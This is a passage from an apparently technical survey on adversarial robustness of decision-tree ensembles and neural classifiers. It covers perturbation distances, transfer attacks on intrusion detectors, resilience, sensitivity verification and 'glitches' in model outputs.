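ε* describes the area around known attacks, and the held-out families lie elsewhere, so this does not make ε* wrong. It does show that robustness at these budgets cannot be used to estimate how well a detector handles new attacks, and that two models with equal robustness can differ greatly on them.

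We cannot tell from this study whether models with larger ε* tend to detect more new attacks. The rank correlation between robustness and detection of new families was 0.60, but with only four models, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about one time in five. The study also measured robustness on models trained with all six families, but each held-out test used a retrained model whose distances are unknown.

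### Attackers who do not know the model

Finding the nearest label change normally requires full knowledge of the model. Many attackers know less, so ε* describes the worst case. These attackers can instead try a transfer attack, in which they train a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the altered input also fools the target.

How much secrecy protects a model depends on whether the attacker can query it. At a budget of 0.5, the intrusion study's convolutional network still detected 75.8% of attack flows under the best transfer attack, but only 22.0% when the attacker could use its gradients. SimBA, which uses only the model's scores and requires no knowledge of how it works, lowered detection to 18.7%. Few deployed detectors reveal exact scores or allow unlimited queries, so an attacker with this access is stronger than most.

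The same transfer attacks barely affected the tree ensembles, which still detected at least 99.9% of flows. But tree ensembles do not always resist transfer attacks. In an experiment by Raj and colleagues, inputs altered to fool a convolutional network reduced a random forest's accuracy to about 27%.

Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied this with Rashomon sets of small decision trees, which contain all the trees that perform almost as well as the best one. They listed the perturbations that fool the best tree and tested the other trees in the set on them. The more a tree's predictions on unaltered inputs differed from the best tree's, the more of the altered inputs it tended to classify correctly.

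Part of this follows from arithmetic. Let L(f) be a model's error rate on the altered inputs, and let H be the share of those inputs on which models f and g disagree. Then

|L(f) − L(g)| ≤ H

A tree that disagrees with the attacked one on 5% of the altered inputs can be at most five percentage points more accurate on them. In the experiment, disagreement on ordinary data, which a defender can measure before any attack, was a useful guide to disagreement under attack. The experiment covered only single trees, so large ensembles might behave differently.

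Hsu and colleagues suggest that a defender could switch to a different tree once an attack becomes known. Switching does not change any tree's ε*, and an attacker who learns which tree is in use can attack it directly. Attacking several trees with the same input is harder, because the perturbation must be at least as large as the largest of their individual distances, and there may be no input that works against all of them. Switching also weakens privacy, since an attacker who sees many different trees can reconstruct more of the training data.

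### Inputs near the test set

We measure ε* on a sample of inputs, but the model will face others. For inputs close to the sample, the measured distance still gives a guarantee. If z lies closer to x than ε*(x), then

ε*(z) ≥ ε*(x) − ‖z − x‖

because a smaller label change from z would also give a label change from x smaller than ε*(x). In the three-stump example, the l_∞ distance at (0, 0) is 0.3, so at (0.1, 0.1) it must be at least 0.2. Here it is exactly 0.2.

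Small shifts in the test data can change robust accuracy at a fixed radius more than they change ordinary accuracy. In *Beyond Robustness* (2021), Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues made 100 alternative test sets by replacing every test input with a random point near it. For an ordinary forest of seven trees on breast-cancer data, with replacements up to 0.07 away in l_∞, robust accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 95.6%, while ordinary accuracy ranged from 94.1% to 95.6%.

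Resilience has been proposed as a stricter measure than robustness. A model is resilient on an input if it classifies the input correctly and no permitted attack can change its prediction for that input or for any point in a chosen neighbourhood, so the share of resilient inputs can't exceed the robust accuracy.

Resilience can reverse a comparison, as the table shows for two single trees of depth 5 on the breast-cancer data. The attacker can change one feature by up to 0.15, and the neighbourhood has an l_∞ radius of 0.05.

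| Training | Robust | Resilient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | **87.4%** |
| Robust | **94.1%** | 79.3% |

The robustly trained tree does better on the test inputs alone but worse when their neighbours are included. Comparing models at a single radius can miss this reversal, as the section on model scores showed for neural networks.

Someone who has already computed ε* may not need a separate resilience test. If the attack radius ε and the neighbourhood radius ρ use the same l_p norm, an attacker who starts anywhere in the neighbourhood can reach exactly the points within ε + ρ of the original input. The model is therefore resilient on a correctly classified input if ε* is greater than ε + ρ, and we can read the result off the robust accuracy curve at radius ε + ρ.

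The shortcut does not work in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, because their attacker changes one feature while the neighbourhood allows every feature to change. They instead search the whole input space for regions where an attack might change the vote, then check whether any neighbourhood touches one of those regions. This took seconds for forests of 9 trees but about 16 minutes for 17 trees.

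### Sensitivity to chosen features

Resilience still covers only inputs near the test set, while global sensitivity does not depend on a test set. A model is globally sensitive to a chosen set of features if there are two inputs that differ only in those features and get clearly different outputs. The features might be protected attributes, such as race or gender, or the ones an attacker controls. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for tree ensembles in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*.

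The three stumps show how this differs from ε*. If only x2 can change, the distance at (0, 0) is infinite because no value of x2 flips the label. But the model is sensitive to x2, since at (0.4, 0) raising x2 above 0.3 flips the label. Infinite distances at every test input would therefore not rule out sensitivity to x2.

If a solver proves that no label-changing pair exists for a set of features, no attack through those features can work on any input, known or new. This guarantee is much stronger than a large ε* on a test set. For the intrusion detectors, such a proof for the 42 changeable features would also cover new attack families, although the model could still mislabel them without any perturbation.

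Finding a pair proves much less, since both inputs may be unlike anything in the data. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the search to pairs close to the dataset. These pairs are more realistic, but an attacker may not stay close to the data.

One pair also doesn't show how common the problem is, so *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* counts sensitive regions. In its worked example, two trees together use two thresholds on each of two features, which makes nine regions. A region is sensitive if moving the first feature across one threshold changes the output by more than 80. Only one pair of neighbouring regions qualifies, with outputs of −15 and 70, so two of the nine regions are sensitive. The count weights every region equally, regardless of its size or how many inputs fall into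 it, so two in nine is not the probability that an attack succeeds.

### Glitches

A small ε* may only mean that an input lies near a sensible boundary. If a university admits everyone above a certain grade, applicants just above and just below the cut-off get different decisions. It would be much stranger to admit someone with a grade of 8.65 but reject otherwise identical applicants with 8.6 and 8.7. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch, meaning that the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly.

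For a classifier, a glitch is a set of three inputs that differ only in one feature, where the outer two share a label and the middle one has another. If the outer two are w apart, the middle one has an ε* of at most w/2 in l_1, l_2 and l_∞. A glitch therefore implies a small distance, though other inputs can have a small distance too.

Chandra and colleagues examined 2,200 test inputs to a boosted model trained on ijcnn1. For 258 of them, the label could change within a radius of 0.004. The training data near 35 of these inputs contained both labels, so we would expect a boundary there. The training data near another 137 contained only one label, and the remaining 86 had too little nearby data to judge. A separate search around the test inputs found only 34 glitches.

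Glitches can help separate strange behaviour from ordinary decision boundaries, although some may reflect real patterns in the data. In an XGBoost model for diagnosing breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of a malignant tumour dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell shape increased slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Finding glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but Chandra and colleagues could usually search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half. They found glitches in almost every model they examined. They suspect that most glitches arise where there is little training data, but have not yet tested this.
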